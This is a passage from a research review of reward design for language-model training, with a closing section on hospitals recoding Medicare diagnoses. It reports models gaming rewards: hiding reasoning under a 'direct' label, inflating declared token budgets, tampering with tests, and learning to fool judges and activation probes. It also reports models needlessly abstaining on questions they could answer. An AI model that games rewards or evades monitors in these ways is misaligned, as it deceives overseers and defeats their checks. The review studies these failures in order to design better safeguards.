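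Gan and colleagues' own method, Thinking-Based Non-Thinking or TNT, sets a separate cap for each question. It keeps AutoThink's rewards but adds a penalty for direct answers that are too long:

| Label and length | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 1 | 0 |
| Direct, within the cap | 2 | −1 |
| Direct, above the cap | −2 | −2 |

TNT sets the cap at twice the average length of the solutions the model writes up after reasoning about the same question, because an honest direct answer should look much like those write-ups. If the model gave no reasoned answers to that question, the cap is 1,000 tokens. In one example, the original model reasoned for 1,342 tokens about a continued fraction and then wrote up the solution in 479. Write-ups of that length would give a cap of 958 tokens, which is enough for the TNT-trained model's 579-token direct answer but not for the original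 model's reasoning.

Suppose the model has reasoned its way to a correct answer and the cap catches a false direct label with probability c. The false label scores 2(1 − c) − 2c = 2 − 4c points on average, and the honest label scores 1. The false label therefore has the higher average score if the cap catches it less than a quarter of the time. This is the audit condition again: compared with the honest label, a false label gains 1 point if it is missed and loses 3 if it is caught. If reasoning makes the model right only 75 percent of the time, the cap needs to catch just over 15 percent of false labels to remove the advantage, because a wrong answer also loses more points under the direct label.

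Unlike a random audit, the cap catches every direct answer above a certain length and none below it. A model can still gain from hidden reasoning that is short enough to fit under the cap.

To test the cap, Gan and colleagues also trained the model without it, and hidden reasoning, rare at first, became normal in its direct answers. They measured the share of direct answers that contained words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", which usually mean that the model is reconsidering something. Without the cap, this share rose from 3.9 percent after 100 training steps to 17.9 percent after 300 and 94.2 percent after 500. With the cap, it was 5.1 percent after 500 steps.

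Gan and colleagues also compared the published 1.5-billion-parameter models on five sets of mathematics problems:

| Method | Guard against false labels | Average tokens in a "direct" answer | AIME24 answers labelled direct | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None needed, as it always reasons | – | 0% | 37.0% |
| AutoThink, stage 1 | None | 5,876 | 22.8% | 34.5% |
| AutoThink, stage 3 | Higher reward for shorter correct answers | 2,570 | 13.3% | 40.0% |
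| AdaptThink | Uniform cap, according to Gan and colleagues | 2,281 | 44.2% | 36.1% |
| TNT | Cap per question | 837 | 1.7% | 41.0% |
| Thinkless | Prior supervised training | 402 | 0% | 36.1% |

Supervised training before reinforcement learning produced the shortest direct answers, but the model ended up slightly less accurate than the original. According to Gan and colleagues, the supervised stage also used about 2 million examples, 50 times as many as the problems used for reinforcement learning, and left the model solving only about 10 percent of AIME24 problems. Fang and colleagues' figures suggest that accuracy after this stage depends on the label. With their largest dataset, the model solved 31 percent when they inserted the reasoning marker and 8 percent when they inserted the short-answer marker.

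TNT had the highest accuracy, but only one point above AutoThink's final stage. Its advantage in length is much larger, though part of it may come from which questions each model answered directly. Hard problems need longer answers even without hidden reasoning, and the TNT model almost never used the direct label on AIME24. AMC23, an easier competition set, allows a fairer comparison because TNT and a version of AdaptThink with no bonus used the direct label about equally often, on 29 and 28 percent of answers. TNT's direct answers on that set averaged 859 tokens, and AdaptThink's averaged 3,507.

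Without the bonus, AdaptThink gives the model no extra reward for falsely labeling an answer as direct. Surprisingly, the direct answers from this version were longer, averaging 3,246 tokens across all five sets, compared with 2,281 with the usual bonus. The bonus therefore can't explain all the hidden reasoning, and removing the bonus would not be enough to make the labels accurate. AdaptThink makes half of the training answers start as direct ones and rewards correct results. Reasoning helps the model get those answers right, so training can reinforce reasoning in them even without the bonus.

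### Whether the model could raise its own cap

TNT's cap depends on the model's own answers, so the model could in principle raise it. The reward doesn't discourage long write-ups in reasoned answers, and if these grew from 500 tokens to 1,500, the cap on direct answers would rise from 1,000 to 3,000. The model could also label all its answers to an easy question as direct. If the write-ups would have averaged 300 tokens, the cap would then be the default of 1,000 instead of 600.

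However, GRPO gives the model little incentive to learn to pad its write-ups, because a padded answer earns the same 1 or 0 as a concise one. Raising the cap helps only the direct answers in the group, and when those earn 2 points, the padded answer's relative score falls. A model that had learned how TNT sets the cap might still pad its write-ups to raise it, but the direct answers averaged 837 tokens, which does not suggest that this happened. A developer could prevent such padding by taking the write-ups from the original model, but the cap would then no longer adjust as the model learned to write more concisely.

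Measuring hidden reasoning is also difficult. Gan and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both count words such as "Wait", but a model can reason without using them. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied Qwen3 models, in which the prompt, rather than the model, switches reasoning on or off. With reasoning off, an 8-billion-parameter version used such words only 24 times in all its AIME24 answers, compared with 23,222 times with reasoning on. But a second AI model that read the answers found reasoning in 98 percent of those written with reasoning off. That figure may be too high, because the second model counted any chain of reasoning in the visible text, which could include ordinary worked solutions.

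The word count would become even less reliable if it affected the reward. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving no reward to direct answers that contain hidden reasoning. If the program searched for "Wait" to find them, the model could learn to reason without writing "Wait". A token limit is harder to get around this way, because tokens are what the developer wants to save.

### Declaring a token budget

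*SelfBudgeter* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) has the model declare how many tokens it will need instead of choosing between two modes. The model declares this budget before it answers, so a user can see it and decide whether to wait. During training, the program checks every declaration against an exact token count, but the model could still get a higher reward by declaring a budget that was too high.

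For a correct answer of length ℓ with a declared budget b, the score is

0.5 + 0.25 × [1 + cos(π × |ℓ − (1 − α)b| / (2αb))],

where α is the tolerance. The formula applies when the length is within α × b of the budget, and otherwise the score is 0.5. To encourage brevity, Li and colleagues made the score highest at the lower end of the permitted range. With a tolerance of 0.5, the best score goes to an answer that uses exactly half of its budget.

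A correct answer of 1,000 tokens scores 0.75 if the model declared a budget of 1,000, because the cosine is 0. If the model declared 2,000, the answer uses half of the budget, so the cosine is 1 and the score is 1.0. The model could also earn 1.0 by declaring 1,000 and answering correctly in 500 tokens, but declaring a larger budget is much easier than halving the answer.

Li and colleagues limit this with a ceiling that the model can't influence during training. They first have the original model answer each question. If its answer is correct, the length of that answer becomes the ceiling, and declaring a higher budget loses 0.4 points. With a ceiling of 1,500 tokens, declaring 2,000 for the 1,000-token answer would earn only 0.6, less than the 0.75 for declaring honestly. But declaring 1,500 would avoid the deduction and earn about 0.97, so the model would still score higher by exaggerating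 up to the ceiling than by being honest.

Li and colleagues set no ceiling on the budget when the original model gets a question wrong, because a wrong answer doesn't show how many tokens a correct one would take. The model might have needed to reason for longer, or it might have misunderstood the question in the first line. A ceiling based on the failed attempt could penalise reasoning that the question requires. Without one, though, exaggeration is unlimited on the questions that are hardest for the model.

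The ceiling had the most effect on easy questions, where the original model usually succeeded. Without it, the average answer on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, grew from 1,232 to 2,151 tokens. On AIME 2025, where the original model solved 22 percent of the problems, the average grew from 4,288 to 4,672.

With the tolerance fixed at 0.5, the model behaved as expected from the formula. It first learned to match its budgets to the length of its answers. Later in training it inflated the budgets, so that its answers fell towards the lower end of the permitted range. When Li and colleagues fixed the tolerance at a tighter 0.2, the answers became too short and accuracy on AIME 2025 fell to 10 percent.

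They therefore lowered the tolerance steadily during training, from 6.0 to 0.1. At 6.0, the declared budget hardly affects the score: a budget that matches the answer earns 0.75, and an enormous one earns at most 0.81. At 0.1, the best budget for a 1,000-token answer is 1,111 tokens, which earns 1.0, while an accurate budget of 1,000 still earns 0.75. By the end, the model gains as much from exaggerating as it did with a tolerance of 0.5, but the exaggeration that scores best is only 11 percent. The tolerance reaches 1 about 85 percent of the way through training, when an enormous budget would earn almost the full point on a question without a ceiling.

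With this schedule, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers were 61 percent shorter on average than the original model's. Its accuracy rose from 73 to 84 percent on GSM8K and fell from 22 to 21 percent on AIME 2025.

An earlier version used a tolerance of 0.2, at which an answer scores best when it uses 80 percent of its budget. The model closely matched this on GSM8K, where each extra token in the declared budget went with 0.79 extra tokens in the answer. The pattern didn't hold on MATH500, a harder set, where the figure was 1.03.

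A formula that peaked when the length equalled the budget would remove the gain from exaggerating the budget. The developer could then reward short answers separately. SelfBudgeter uses one score for both purposes, and the model can raise that score by changing only the budget.

### Measuring difficulty instead of asking

A developer can also let the model choose a label but set the label's value from measurements. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ADaPT*, have the model answer each question several times, half of them with reasoning and half directly, and compare the accuracy of the two modes. The reward for choosing to reason is

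−[α(A_d − γ) + (1 − α)(A_d − A_r)],

where A_d and A_r are the accuracies of direct and reasoned answers, γ is the accuracy that direct answers ought to reach, and α sets the weight of each comparison. Suppose the two comparisons count equally and γ is 80 percent. If direct answers are right 60 percent of the time and reasoned ones 90 percent, choosing to reason earns an extra 0.25 points. If both are right 95 percent of the time, it loses 0.075.

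This reward affects only the first token, so it doesn't discourage long correct answers. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with it averaged 1,031 tokens per answer, compared with 1,540 under ordinary GRPO, and its accuracy was only slightly lower, at 62.7 percent instead of 63.3. But the reward doesn't prevent the model from reasoning under the direct label, which would raise the measured accuracy of "direct" answers and reduce the incentive to choose the reasoning label. In practice, answers stayed short when the direct label was forced, averaging 423 tokens, perhaps because the model had first learned the two formats in supervised training.

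*Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's solve rate to measure a question's difficulty, instead of a label. The 15-billion-parameter model attempts each question several times during training, and the solve rate is the share of attempts that are correct. Answers start to lose points as they approach the limit of about 16,000 tokens. For correct answers, the program multiplies this deduction by the solve rate. A correct answer that would lose 0.5 points on a question the model always solves loses 0.125 on one it solves a quarter of the time.

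The solve rate also comes from the model's own answers, but manipulating it loses more points than it gains. Suppose all eight attempts at a question are correct and each loses 0.5 points for length. If the model failed one on purpose, the other seven would each lose about 0.06 fewer points, or 0.44 fewer in total, but the failed attempt would lose the whole point for a correct answer. In AutoThink, by contrast, a false label loses no points unless the answer is wrong.

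Apriel-Reasoner's answers were 30 to 50 percent shorter than those of the model it started from, and it scored higher on tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming. But the starting model had never had reinforcement learning, so the higher scores may have come from reinforcement learning in general. Pardinas and colleagues didn't compare their penalty with rival methods using the same amount of computing. The penalty is also weak where the solve rate is low, so it does little to make the model cut wasted words from correct answers to hard questions. The model doesn't declare how much it will reason, so a user can't tell in advance how long an answer will take.

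A uniform length penalty is even simpler. Each token in a correct answer lowers the reward by the same amount on every question, so the method doesn't require a measure of difficulty or a label that the model could falsify. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found in *Think Dense, Not Long* that this penalty can reduce accuracy. On GSM8K, it cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average answer from 1,683 tokens to 421, and accuracy fell from 81.2 to 76.1 percent. On AIME 2025, the model scored 23.3 percent with the penalty and 25.0 percent after training without it.

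They argue that part of the problem is how group-based training compares answers. A wrong answer scores 0 however long it is, so it lowers the average length against which the method judges correct answers. If two of eight answers are correct and each is 4,000 tokens long, that average is 1,000 tokens, and the method treats each correct answer as 3,000 tokens too long. This weakens the reward for being right, especially on questions the model rarely solves.

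Peng and colleagues also argue that a fixed penalty removes necessary reasoning on hard questions and is too weak on easy ones. Their results fit this claim less well, because accuracy fell by 9 points on GSM8K, the easiest set, but by less than 2 on AIME 2025, compared with training without a penalty. The model seems to have shortened its answers to easy questions too much.

The alternative penalty compares lengths only among correct answers and, like Apriel-Reasoner's, scales with the solve rate. With it, the model scored 85.0 percent on GSM8K using 1,211 tokens and 26.5 percent on AIME 2025 using 9,616. Across four test sets, its answers were slightly longer than under the uniform penalty (4,908 tokens against 4,747), and its accuracy was about 4 points higher. The two runs also used different update rules, so the penalty may not account for the whole difference.

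### Larger models

The models that chose their own label or budget in these experiments all had at most 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The 10,845-token result comes from a model with 1.5 billion. The experiments don't show how larger models would choose, because Apriel-Reasoner declares nothing and the prompt sets Qwen3's mode.

The results at 7 billion parameters are mixed. After training with TNT, the larger model used the direct label on 58 percent of its answers to one problem set, compared with 11 percent for the smaller model. Its direct answers across all five sets were still fairly short, averaging 1,202 tokens, and it was slightly more accurate than before training. A more capable model can solve more questions without long reasoning, so it can honestly use the label more often.

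The results in AdaptThink may be less encouraging. In the smaller model, the share of direct answers containing words such as "Wait" was 8.2 percent before training and 7.9 percent afterwards. In the larger model, it rose from 0.9 to 4.2 percent. Zhang and colleagues consider this a slight increase, but by this rough measure, training made hidden reasoning more common only in the more capable model.

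## Training experiments in which the label is checked against the answer or the work

"I don't know" is another label that a model chooses for itself, and choosing it avoids the penalty for a wrong answer. Under the abstention rewards described earlier, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error loses points, so a model lowers its own score by declining a question it could probably answer. Yet some models trained this way stopped answering questions they had always got right.

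### When errors cost too much

Bottman and Oblomkov trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with this reward on GSM8K, the set of primary-school maths problems. Before training, the model was right 70.1 percent of the time when it answered. At that rate, answering and abstaining score equally well on average if the penalty is 0.701 / 0.299, or 2.34 points. The simple prediction is that the model keeps answering below 2.34 and stops answering above it. They trained it for 100 steps at four penalties and then tested it on 500 new problems:

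| Penalty for an error | Multiple of 2.34 | Runs | New problems answered "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.25 | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.88 | 0.8 | 1 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 1.25 | 1 | 6% |
| 9.38 | 4 | 2 | 99% or more in both |

Before training, the figure was 2 percent, so the two smaller penalties changed almost nothing. A penalty of 2.93 makes answering worthwhile only above 75 percent accuracy, so the model should have stopped answering. It kept answering because it got better at maths and passed that threshold within 40 steps. Accuracy also rose at the smallest penalty, to 79 percent, even though the model hardly ever abstained there, so the improvement didn't come just from skipping hard problems.

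Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race in which the model has to improve before abstentions replace the answers it learns from. At a penalty of 9.38, the model needed 90 percent accuracy but reached 80 percent in one run and 77 percent in the other. By step 80, the training samples in both runs no longer contained any answers.

The run at 2.93 also abstained somewhat selectively. It declined 11 percent of the problems that the original model had solved in at most five of eight attempts, and 1 percent of the rest. It still answered 89 percent of the problems that the original model had often got wrong, although training may have made some of them easy enough to be worth answering. The run at 9.38 was not selective. It declined every problem that the model had solved in all eight attempts before training, even though answering those would have earned a point each time.

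### Why the right reward gave the wrong labels

Each problem has its own reward, but training changes one set of weights that the model uses for all of them. At a penalty of 9.38, answering a problem the model always solves scores 1 point more than abstaining, while answering one it solves half the time scores 4.2 points less on average. The harder problem therefore pushes the model towards "I don't know" about four times as strongly as the easy one pushes it towards answering. If an update on one problem also changes the reply to the other, the model learns to say "I don't know" to both.

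Bottman and Oblomkov measured this spillover in a logic task, where a 3-billion-parameter model judged whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules. Before reinforcement learning, an update on problems where the conclusion follows changed the verdict on problems where it doesn't about as much as an update on the latter problems did (a ratio of 1.03). This suggests that each update shifted the model's verdicts on all the problems together. They don't give this ratio for the maths problems, but the same thing may have happened there, which would explain why the average decided the outcome.

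Once the model always abstains on an easy problem, all the replies in a group earn 0. With no difference in reward to compare, training on that problem no longer discourages abstaining.

A model that mislabels cases in this way may still be able to tell them apart. In the logic task, "it follows" earned 0.6 points without a proof, and some models came to give that verdict almost every time. Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations before training. When they applied it to these models after training, it still scored a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one 92 to 99 percent of the time.

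The opposite verdict, "it doesn't follow", earned points only if the model also listed everything that does follow and a program accepted the list. In one comparison, this verdict initially earned about 5 percent more points on average. All four runs became much less honest at first, with one falling to 6 percent, but they recovered to between 68 and 85 percent as the lists improved. In four control runs, the program ignored the list and awarded points at random, with the same average at the start. Honesty fell to 1 percent or less in all four. The checked runs recovered because better lists earned more points.

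Starting with a more favourable reward also helped. In a harder version of the task, models trained from the start with a reward that slightly favoured the unproved verdict ended between 20 and 47 percent honest. When Bottman and Oblomkov first rewarded only proven verdicts and then switched to that reward, the model ended between 78 and 82 percent honest in all three runs.

Giving a much larger reward for the honest verdict caused a different problem. When two models were trained to review computer programs, trying to prove a bug initially earned three times as much reward on average, including failed attempts, as the unchecked verdict "correct". After training, the models called only 45 and 52 percent of the correct programs correct, down from 80 and 74 percent before. When trying to prove a bug initially earned only twice as much, there was no such drop by the end of training.

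### Varying the reward for abstention

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, fixed the penalty for an error at 1 point and varied the reward for "I don't know" instead. If that reward is r, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. They trained models with 2 and 4 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams:

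| Reward for "I don't know" | Chance of being right needed to answer | Abstention, 2B model | Abstention, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

When they had to answer every question, the smaller model was originally right 46.8 percent of the time and the larger one 67.5 percent. The smaller model went from mostly answering to mostly abstaining as the threshold passed its average accuracy, which fits the maths result. The larger model abstained more selectively, and the threshold never passed its average accuracy. With a reward of 0.3, the larger model was right on 82 percent of the questions it answered. However, it correctly answered only 48 percent of all questions, down from 67.5 percent, so nearly half of its abstentions may have replaced correct answers. The test had only about 100 questions,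 so differences of a few points mean little.

On a set of harder maths problems, the result depended on what the model had learned beforehand. With a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, the smaller model never abstained after reinforcement learning alone, and it answered 66 percent of the problems correctly. Jha and colleagues then repeated the training after a supervised stage that taught the model to say "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong. With the same reward, it abstained on 81 percent of the problems and answered 9 percent correctly. They attribute the lack of abstentions in the first run to too little exploration, because the original model abstained on only 0.03 percent of the problems and training rarely had an abstention to reinforce. That is probably part of the reason, but the model was also right often enough that answering earned a higher average reward than abstaining.

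### A reward that follows measured success

Pan and colleagues use a method called TruthRL as a baseline. It gives the same three rewards on every question: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. They object that this treats all questions as equally difficult. Their method, TIAR, estimates difficulty from the model's answers during training. They calculate that abstaining should be worth 1 − 2p̂, where p̂ is the share of attempted answers that are correct. That is 1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed.

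When this number was put directly into the reward in a test, accuracy fell from 67.1 to 66.3 percent. GRPO compares every reply with the group's average, so on a hard question, a higher reward for abstaining raises the average and weakens the reinforcement of the few correct answers. TIAR therefore calculates the advantages with TruthRL's rewards, then adds 1 − 2p̂ only to those of the abstentions.

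Suppose a group of eight replies contains two correct answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions. TruthRL gives each abstention an advantage of about 0.30. A third of the attempted answers were correct, so TIAR adds 0.33 to that advantage, roughly doubling it. The correct answers keep their advantage of about 1.5.

However, TIAR doesn't change when abstaining is the better choice. An attempt is worth 2p̂ − 1 on average, which is less than either a fixed abstention reward of 0 or TIAR's varying reward of 1 − 2p̂ exactly when p̂ is below one half. The varying reward just makes the model learn this threshold faster. TIAR also doesn't help when every reply to a question is "I don't know", as happened when the maths model got stuck, because there are no attempts from which to estimate p̂.

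The measured gains are small. Pan and colleagues trained models with 8 billion parameters for 20 steps and tested them on 31 sets of questions, using a score that combines how many unanswerable questions a model declines with how many of its abstentions are justified. TIAR beat TruthRL on 17 of the 31 sets by this score, and on 11 of 24 by accuracy. Applying the adjustment at 0.3 of full strength made both measures collapse, although half and full strength worked. Each setting had a single training run, so chance could account for much of the difference.

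### Letting the data set decide which questions have answers

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths questions that their data set had already marked as answerable or not. An unanswerable question might ask for x² + y without saying anything about y. The model still chooses whether to say "I don't know", but the data set determines how that reply scores:

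| Reply | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", without it | −1 | 0.3 |

To earn the full point, the model must say what is missing, and a second AI model compares its explanation with a reference. This makes abstaining without an explanation much less attractive. Suppose the model would solve 60 percent of answerable questions of a certain kind. If its explanations are right 80 percent of the time, abstaining has a higher expected score than answering when the model is more than about 65 percent sure that a question has no answer. If it can only say "I don't know", it must be 84 percent sure.

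On a test set of about 2,900 questions, the trained model declined 68.1 percent of the unanswerable ones, up from 9.4 percent, and explained 55.1 percent correctly, up from 0.6 percent. Its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8 to 57.2 percent, and the share of them it declined rose from 18.8 to 20.4 percent. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model without this training, declined 52.2 percent of the unanswerable questions.

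The penalty for a false "I don't know" had a large effect. When Liang and colleagues removed it, the model declined 36.2 percent of the answerable questions and its accuracy on them fell to 46.1 percent. Removing the reward for explanations mattered less, perhaps because a supervised stage had already taught the model how to explain. Without the reward, it explained 50.2 percent of the unanswerable questions correctly. Without the supervised stage, it declined almost as many of the unanswerable questions but explained only 8.5 percent correctly.

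Unlike the simpler abstention rewards, this reward teaches the model to guess when an answerable question is too hard for it. On such a question, an honest "I don't know" loses a point and a wrong guess loses nothing. The reward relies on the data set's label for whether the question has an answer, and doesn't measure whether the model knows it. When Liang and colleagues trained the model without unanswerable questions, it became more accurate on answerable ones (67.5 percent) and almost stopped abstaining.

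### Telling a model the scoring rule

If models could follow a scoring rule stated in the prompt, a developer could set the confidence threshold for answering each question without retraining. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested whether they can, using 12 versions of four openly published models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Under the rule in the prompt, an abstention earned t points, a correct answer 1 and a wrong answer 0, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right was above t.

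At t = 0.75, the models abstained on an average of 20 percent of the questions. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised this to 91 percent. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the instruction and by 5.5 points without it. One model made inconsistent decisions on up to 40 percent of questions, such as declining at a low threshold and answering at a higher one.

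Poor estimates of their own accuracy can't fully explain why these models didn't follow the threshold. Moon gave them the probability that an answer was correct and asked whether to submit it, so they only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.037.

More capable models do somewhat better. Moon cites an earlier test in which four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four would have scored higher by abstaining on everything.

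Training on stated thresholds hasn't solved the problem yet. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow two thresholds, but the model didn't apply others consistently. Terven and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a 14-billion-parameter model, with thresholds of 60, 75 and 90 percent in training and 65 and 85 percent in the main tests. None of the changes they compared, including making the reward depend on the threshold in the prompt, produced a consistent gain.

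Taking the decision away from the model that wrote the answer worked better. A separately trained copy estimated whether each answer was right, and the system showed the answer only if the estimate was above the threshold. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, this selector let through answers to 30.9 percent of the questions, and 14.5 percent of those answers were wrong. A filter based on the original model's own confidence let through answers to 20.2 percent, and 23.0 percent of those were wrong. On questions from a second data set, the selector still scored worse than never answering. The selector was also trained on 2,000 questions, while the reinforcement-learning runs used 504, so the two approaches weren't compared on equal terms.

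### Judges that penalise cheating

A maths answer is easy to check, but developers often have no reference against which to check a longer piece of work. They can instead have a second AI model read each response and deduct points for apparent cheating. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested such penalties on a 4-billion-parameter model, with ten training runs for each setting. In their main task, the model wrote programs and could earn full marks by interfering with the tests instead of solving the problem. Without a second model checking its responses, it learned to do this in all ten runs.

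The judge was a 235-billion-parameter model. Its prompt described the task and reward hacking in general, but not this loophole. Wong and colleagues set its threshold so that it should wrongly flag about 5 percent of honest responses. They also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activations. With either the judge or the probe, a flagged response lost as many points as passing the tests would earn, but the model still learned to cheat in most runs.

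To test how much of this was due to ordinary mistakes, they simulated judges that had the correct verdict but randomly gave the wrong one 10, 30 or 50 percent of the time. A response that passes the tests earns 3.5 points, and being flagged as cheating subtracts 3, so a cheating response averages 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points when the judge is 90 percent accurate. An honest attempt averages about 1.25, because the model solves 35 percent of the problems and loses some points to false alarms. By the same calculation, cheating scores higher than an honest attempt when the judge's accuracy falls below about 82 percent.

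The simulated judges with 90 and 70 percent accuracy did at least as well as the real judge and the probe, which had been at least as accurate before training. Cheating is still rewarded on average when a judge is 70 percent accurate, so the real judge and the probe performed very badly during training. Their mistakes followed patterns, and the model learned to produce the kinds of responses they misjudged.

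The judge read what a response said about its code as well as the code itself, and it was slightly more likely to miss cheating when the response explained or justified what it had done. An explanation followed the code in 5 percent of the cheating responses without a judge and in 29 percent with one. Accuracy on these responses fell by 43 percent for the original judge and by 30 to 34 percent for three other judges that had played no part in the training, so a developer can't assume that a second judge will catch what the first one missed.

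More capable judges held up better during training, though all the judges had scored about the same in tests beforehand. The model trained with the best judge solved 19.4 percent of new problems, compared with 12.7 percent when trained with the original judge. Letting judges reason before giving a verdict improved one judge and made another worse.

Penalties half as large as the reward for passing the tests didn't stop the cheating, nor did judges set to flag only the clearest cases. Heavier and more frequent penalties did reduce it, but they also increased the incentive to fool the monitor. Under the heaviest penalty, which was proportional to the monitor's score, 40 percent of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers. Dropping flagged responses from training instead of penalising them stopped the model from learning to disguise its activations from the probe, but made no difference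 with the judge.

Easier problems also reduced cheating, because training reinforces honest work only if that work is rewarded often enough. The model learned to cheat in all unmonitored runs when it could already solve 20 percent of the training problems, but in only 60 percent of runs when it could already solve 49 percent.

Wong and colleagues then combined a more capable judge, a lower threshold for flagging and easier problems in two other tasks. In one, the model answered medical questions and could earn half a point by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. The improved judge cut this behaviour by 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the other, the model wrote short biographies and could raise its score by inventing details. The simple judge had no effect on this cheating, but the improved judge cut its rate by 86 percentage points. That reduction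 required both the lower threshold and the improved judge.

### Checking only some of the work

A more reliable check looks at what the work does and ignores what the response says about it. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, a cheap test that the model could fool scored every program, and the problem's full test suite then checked some of those that had passed. The 4-billion-parameter model was already cheating in 24 percent of its responses when the audits began. A caught cheat scored −2.5 instead of 3.5, while an ordinary failure scored 0.5. After 40 more training steps, the results depended heavily on which programs the audits had covered:

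| Passing programs checked | Share checked | Cheating in the last ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 53% |
| Chosen at random | 33% | 46–56% |
| Whole groups, chosen at random | 33% | 36–52% |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | 33% | Almost none |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | 20% | 0.1% and 0.3% |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | 10% | 40% and 45% |

The targeted audits worked because GRPO rewards a success most when it is rare. A response that passes by cheating has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only one in a group of 16 to pass, but about 0.56 if 12 pass. Checking the groups with few passes therefore removes the strongest reinforcement of cheating. The targeted audits also needed about half as many checks as the random audits, because the number of passing programs fell along with the cheating.

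Only taking back the gain from cheating did much worse. When a caught cheat scored 0.5, the same as an honest failure, targeted audits left cheating at 46 percent. Even checking every passing program left it at 21, 8 and 1 percent in three runs. In theory, taking back the gain is enough if the auditor catches every cheat. But in a group where every passing response is a cheat, it makes all the scores equal, so training neither encourages nor discourages the cheating.

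*Rent-Seeking Language Models* also tested clawback, auditing a random 5 percent of responses. A judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 68.0 percent of the time, compared with 66.6 percent without audits. Auditing 20 percent and adding a fine raised this to 71.4 percent.

Random audits worked in the digit-replacement task from *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, described earlier. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* reports a second task, an arithmetic puzzle, in which random audits at a rate of 28 percent nearly eliminated cheating. There, the training program divided each correction by the probability of an audit and didn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. But accuracy on new problems ended 6 to 12 percentage points lower than with targeted audits, apparently because the random corrections made training noisier.

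These experiments all measure cheating on a task or the quality of the answers, not how often a model mislabels its own case at different audit rates. There may be no published experiment that measures this, but one would be fairly easy to build from AutoThink, which gives double the reward for correct answers labelled as direct. A developer could apply a length cap to a random 2, 10 or 50 percent of those answers, adjust the penalty to keep its expected value the same, and count how many of the uncapped answers still contained hidden reasoning.

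## What hospitals did when the price of a diagnosis changed

Medicare sometimes changes the price of a diagnosis overnight. Patients are no sicker the next day, so if hospitals start reporting the better-paid diagnosis more often, the price change is the most likely reason.

Most price changes can't be used to tell whether hospitals record more severe diagnoses because they pay more. Medicare recalculates the DRG weights every year from what hospitals charge, and it raises the weight, and so the price, of a group whose patients have become more expensive to treat. If prices and severe diagnoses rise together, sicker patients may have caused both. Researchers therefore look for price changes that had some other cause, such as a new rule or a mistake by Medicare.

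### The 1988 reform

*How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (Dafny, 2003) examines a small change to Medicare's price list. In 1987, about 40 percent of the 473 diagnosis-related groups (DRGs) came in pairs that shared a main diagnosis. Patients went into the better-paid group of the pair if they had a complication or were over 69, and into the lower-paid group otherwise. Government analysts then found that, among patients without complications, hospitals charged only 4 percent more for the older ones, while a complication raised charges by 30 percent. From 1988, Medicare assigned patients to the better-paid group only if they had a complication, regardless of age.

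Medicare then reset the weights, raising those of the better-paid groups by an average of 11.3 percent and cutting those of the lower-paid groups by an average of 6.2 percent. For nutritional and metabolic disorders, the gap between the two weights grew from 0.13 to 0.35. Across all the pairs, the gap grew by an average of 0.20, worth about $875 at 2001 prices. For patients over 69, a recorded complication had previously added nothing to the payment, because their age alone put them in the better-paid group.

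The reform changed prices for 43 percent of Medicare admissions. The new rule had moved many patients from one half of a pair to the other, so Dafny treated each pair as a single group to measure how much more hospitals were paid for these patients. Until 1987, the average price of the pairs followed the same trend as that of the unpaired groups. Afterwards, it was 7.1 percent higher relative to the unpaired groups.

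Hospitals would have received most of this increase without changing any codes. Dafny recalculated the prices as if the share of patients with complications had stayed at its 1987 level, and they still rose by 4.6 percent. Medicare had meant to leave its total payments unchanged, but it set the new weights too high.

To find the recoding, Dafny compared pairs where the gap widened a lot with pairs where it widened less. The share of patients in the better-paid group rose most where the gap had grown most, which would not be expected if patients had simply become sicker everywhere. On average, the wider gap led hospitals to move an extra 1.5 percent of younger patients and 2.2 percent of older ones into the better-paid group. This was worth $330 to $425 million a year to hospitals at 2000 spending levels.

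| Source of the 7.1 percent rise | Estimated contribution |
|---|---|
| Medicare's new weights | 4.6 points |
| Recoding | 0.8 to 1.1 points |
| Remainder, which Dafny attributes to sicker patients | 1.4 to 1.7 points |

The remainder is only what the other two estimates don't account for, so it could include recoding that was equally common in all the pairs, which a comparison between pairs can't detect. Dafny also describes the estimate for older patients as a lower bound.

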